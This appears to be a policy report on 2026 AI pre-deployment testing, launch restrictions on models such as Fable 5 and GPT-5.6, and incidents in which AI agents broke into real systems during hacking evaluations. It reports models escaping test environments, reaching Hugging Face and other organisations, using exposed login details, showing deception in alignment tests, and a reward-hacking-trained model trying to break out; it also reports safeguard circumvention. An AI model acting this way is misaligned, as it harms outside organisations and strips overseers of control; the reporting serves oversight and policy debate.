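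Repairing a flaw also doesn't show that a model is safe. About a year later, AISI's red team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. Suppose two teams separately attack the filter on Larkfield 3, the invented model from earlier examples. Each team finds 10 flaws, two of which the other team also finds. The second team has found a fifth of the first team's flaws, so if it found about the same share of all the flaws, there are about 50. The teams have found 18 between them, so Larkfield could repair every one and still have about 32 left. The true number would probably be higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws. The companies' 2025 accounts don't include the figures needed for such an estimate.

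### Three launches that changed in 2026

Neither company's account mentions a government finding that delayed a launch. OpenAI and AISI chose not to tie their work to a single release, and that work continued while OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 and GPT-5 in August.

The American government's strongest known intervention led to the withdrawal of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, but it did not begin with a government test. Anthropic had released the model on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version for selected partners with fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government then learned that researchers at Amazon had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws. On June 12, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so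 it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic disputed that Amazon's finding was serious, reporting that several less capable models could find the same flaws. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of the research and also found no risks beyond those posed by other public models. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases, but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The government lifted its restrictions on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

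Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It didn't say when they tested the old ones. If it was before June 12, the government restricted the model even though its own testers thought the safeguards were strong. If it was afterwards, CAISI's work may have helped Fable return to the market sooner.

**GPT-5.6.** Of the three cases, OpenAI's launch two weeks after the Fable order comes closest to one in which government vetting limited a release. OpenAI showed officials its plans and the models' capabilities beforehand. At their request, it first released the models on June 26 to a small group of partners, about 20 customers according to O'Brien. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that the strongest version did not cross the company's critical threshold for hacking. The government hasn't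 published a test result that would explain its request, so outsiders can't tell whether officials had found a specific danger or wanted more time.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after its own tests. Reuters reported the decision on September 28 in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

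This is the clearest of the three cases of a test stopping a release, and some evidence that a company will accept a commercial cost for safety. The cost may have been modest, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the test and made the decision, so the case is little evidence of what would happen if AISI found a problem that OpenAI considered acceptable.

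Government tests may have influenced other launches without the public knowing. AISI could warn a company privately, and the company could postpone its launch by a week without saying why. Companies may also build stronger safeguards because they expect AISI to try to break those safeguards. British ministers don't comment on individual tests and CAISI now publishes little about American models, so the lack of public cases is only weak evidence that the tests have no effect.

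Testers can influence a release only if they see the model in time. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* pointed out that AISI missed the period when Anthropic could still have changed Mythos 5.1's safeguards before launch.

### Whether companies could say no

CNBC reported on July 17, 2026, that the government would have to approve the companies' partner lists, which raised the question of how voluntary the system was. The story, reproduced in ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), relied on two people familiar with the matter. The White House official who called participation voluntary also told CNBC that decisions on the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

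The official described Executive Order 14409 accurately, but the companies had just seen what the government could do under other laws. In *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, Kahn (2026) reported that the June order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, and that the company had recently filed for a stock market listing. A company preparing to sell shares has a strong reason to avoid suddenly losing its best product.

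OpenAI agreed to the limited launch of GPT-5.6, calling it the strongest path to a wider release within weeks, but publicly objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". On the day the US lifted export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, Anthropic promised to give the government more early access to its models and safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had attached conditions to lifting the controls. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* described those conditions as "the price of getting back online".

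The companies also had their own reasons to cooperate, as their existing early-access programmes show, and OpenAI was still able to criticise the process. Even so, while the requests were legally voluntary, the companies had less practical choice that summer than the word suggests.

This kind of pressure can make test results affect what companies release, but only if officials base their decisions on those results. Anthropic said the letter ordering the June restrictions gave no specific details of the government's concern. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, complained to the Associated Press that officials were deciding company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but under a transparent process set out in law. Such a process could require officials to name the test a model failed and what the company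 must fix.

### The break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several organisations discovered that AI models had reached real systems during tests of their hacking ability.

| Where it happened | What the models reached | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own tests | Hugging Face's systems and accounts on four other services | Security staff at both companies noticed unusual activity |
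| Anthropic's tests in an environment run by the testing firm Irregular | Systems of three organisations | Anthropic reviewed old records after OpenAI's disclosure |
| Irregular's tests of OpenAI models | One real website | Irregular told OpenAI |
| AISI's tests of Anthropic and OpenAI models | GitHub and other public services, and real people | AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers |

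AISI discovered only one of these incidents, the one in its own tests. This is unsurprising, because pre-deployment testing measures what a model can do, not whether its developer can contain it. AISI had already measured the ability involved in the Hugging Face incident. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed that incident on July 21, it cited AISI's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could increasingly sustain long, complicated cyber operations, and concluded that this ability extended to real-world settings. AISI had identified a real danger, but OpenAI's own test environment still wasn't secure.

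In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said people had lumped together different failures. OpenAI's agents found a way out of a closed environment, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and tests by Anthropic and Meta were accidentally connected to the internet. He said the common failure was that "they weren't being monitored".

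The dates support him. Anthropic didn't discover its earliest incidents, which happened in April, until July 24. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that it searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. AISI noticed its problem sooner, but still late. Its *Incident Report* (2026) says its agents had been acting against outsiders since July 25, three days before the alert. AISI then stopped the tests within about an hour. It admitted that its general security monitoring had caught the problem, because it had no system for watching the test as it ran.

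### What companies disclosed

Hugging Face had already announced the break-in when OpenAI said its models were responsible, so OpenAI could not have kept the incident secret. But it volunteered that an unreleased prototype had been involved. A week later it added that the models had also used exposed login details for a few accounts elsewhere.

Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence that companies will voluntarily report embarrassing findings. The company reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. It informed them within three days of finding the incidents and told the public three days after that.

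OpenAI's disclosure also helped expose the other cases. It prompted Anthropic's review, and Anthropic alerted Irregular on July 27. Two days later, Irregular told OpenAI about a similar incident with OpenAI's models (OpenAI, 2026). If OpenAI hadn't disclosed its role, some of these cases might have stayed hidden for much longer. But voluntary disclosure is uneven. OpenAI didn't submit the report that European law required after its models escaped in May in the RubyGems incident.

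Government testers were not especially fast either. AISI found the problem in its own tests on July 28 but did not tell OpenAI until August 3 that an OpenAI model was involved. AISI needed time to review all 122 runs, but a preliminary warning could have helped OpenAI check its other tests sooner.

### What companies changed afterwards

OpenAI shut down the prototype, encrypted it and removed researchers' access. It had never planned to release that model, and it said no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in breaking into Hugging Face. It also tightened controls on its research systems, which slowed its work somewhat, and brought in two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour. OpenAI later published a technical report whose remedies include better network protection, closer monitoring of models' reasoning and a more centralised response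 to incidents.

Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside organisations and, more briefly, its own hacking tests. It also halted some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a new filter that responds when a model tries to leave a test. It can block the attempt, end the task and alert a person. Anthropic also asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running tests without internet access by default, telling the model what is off limits, confirming that the task is solvable and watching the test as it runs.

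Anthropic suspected that flawed training had contributed to the incidents. Models sometimes learn to cheat when a training task rewards a high score without checking how they got it. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that allowed cheating, then placed it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. This model tried to break out and attack simulated systems, while the company's public models did not misbehave to the same degree. The experiment supports the idea that such training can cause this behaviour, but doesn't show how much flawed training contributed to the real incidents.

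These changes went well beyond repairing individual flaws, but it is less clear whether they affected any launch. When Anthropic published its account on August 31, some training was still paused and METR's independent review was still being planned. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 the next day, without waiting for that review. The pauses may have delayed those models, or Anthropic may have finished the necessary work in time.

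### How governments responded

The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that on the day AISI discovered the problem, it cut off all users' access to the models it had been testing, and that authorities including the National Cyber Security Centre were briefed. The British government could act quickly because it ran the tests itself.

*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (Revell, 2026) reported on July 23 that the White House was monitoring the Hugging Face incident. The voluntary tests of AI models' hacking abilities that the White House completed in August were already due under the June executive order, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). Members of both parties criticized the administration's limited response, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump under bipartisan fire after OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents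 go rogue*.

The Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI with a letter to Sam Altman on September 9, citing "new, disturbing evidence" (Reuters, *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless" (Kapko, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, 2026). He wanted documents and answers to 16 questions by October 1. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) urged Congress to look for systemic failures and prepare the ground for regulation, since an inquiry into one company could miss problems that several companies share.

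It is also uncertain whether a court could punish the companies. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a debate over whether to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, America's main hacking law, consumer protection rules or new legislation. The hacking law is hard to apply because it mostly concerns people who intentionally access a computer without permission. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. The EU is preparing investigations that may test its own law.

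The American government responded far more forcefully in June, when it restricted Fable because researchers had made it identify software flaws, than in July, after models had broken into real companies. This difference is partly defensible, because Fable was on sale to the public, while the models in the tests were running without their usual safeguards. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour in its three incidents, so withdrawing the public versions might have achieved little. But a system that concentrates on releases has a gap, because the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face was never going to be released.
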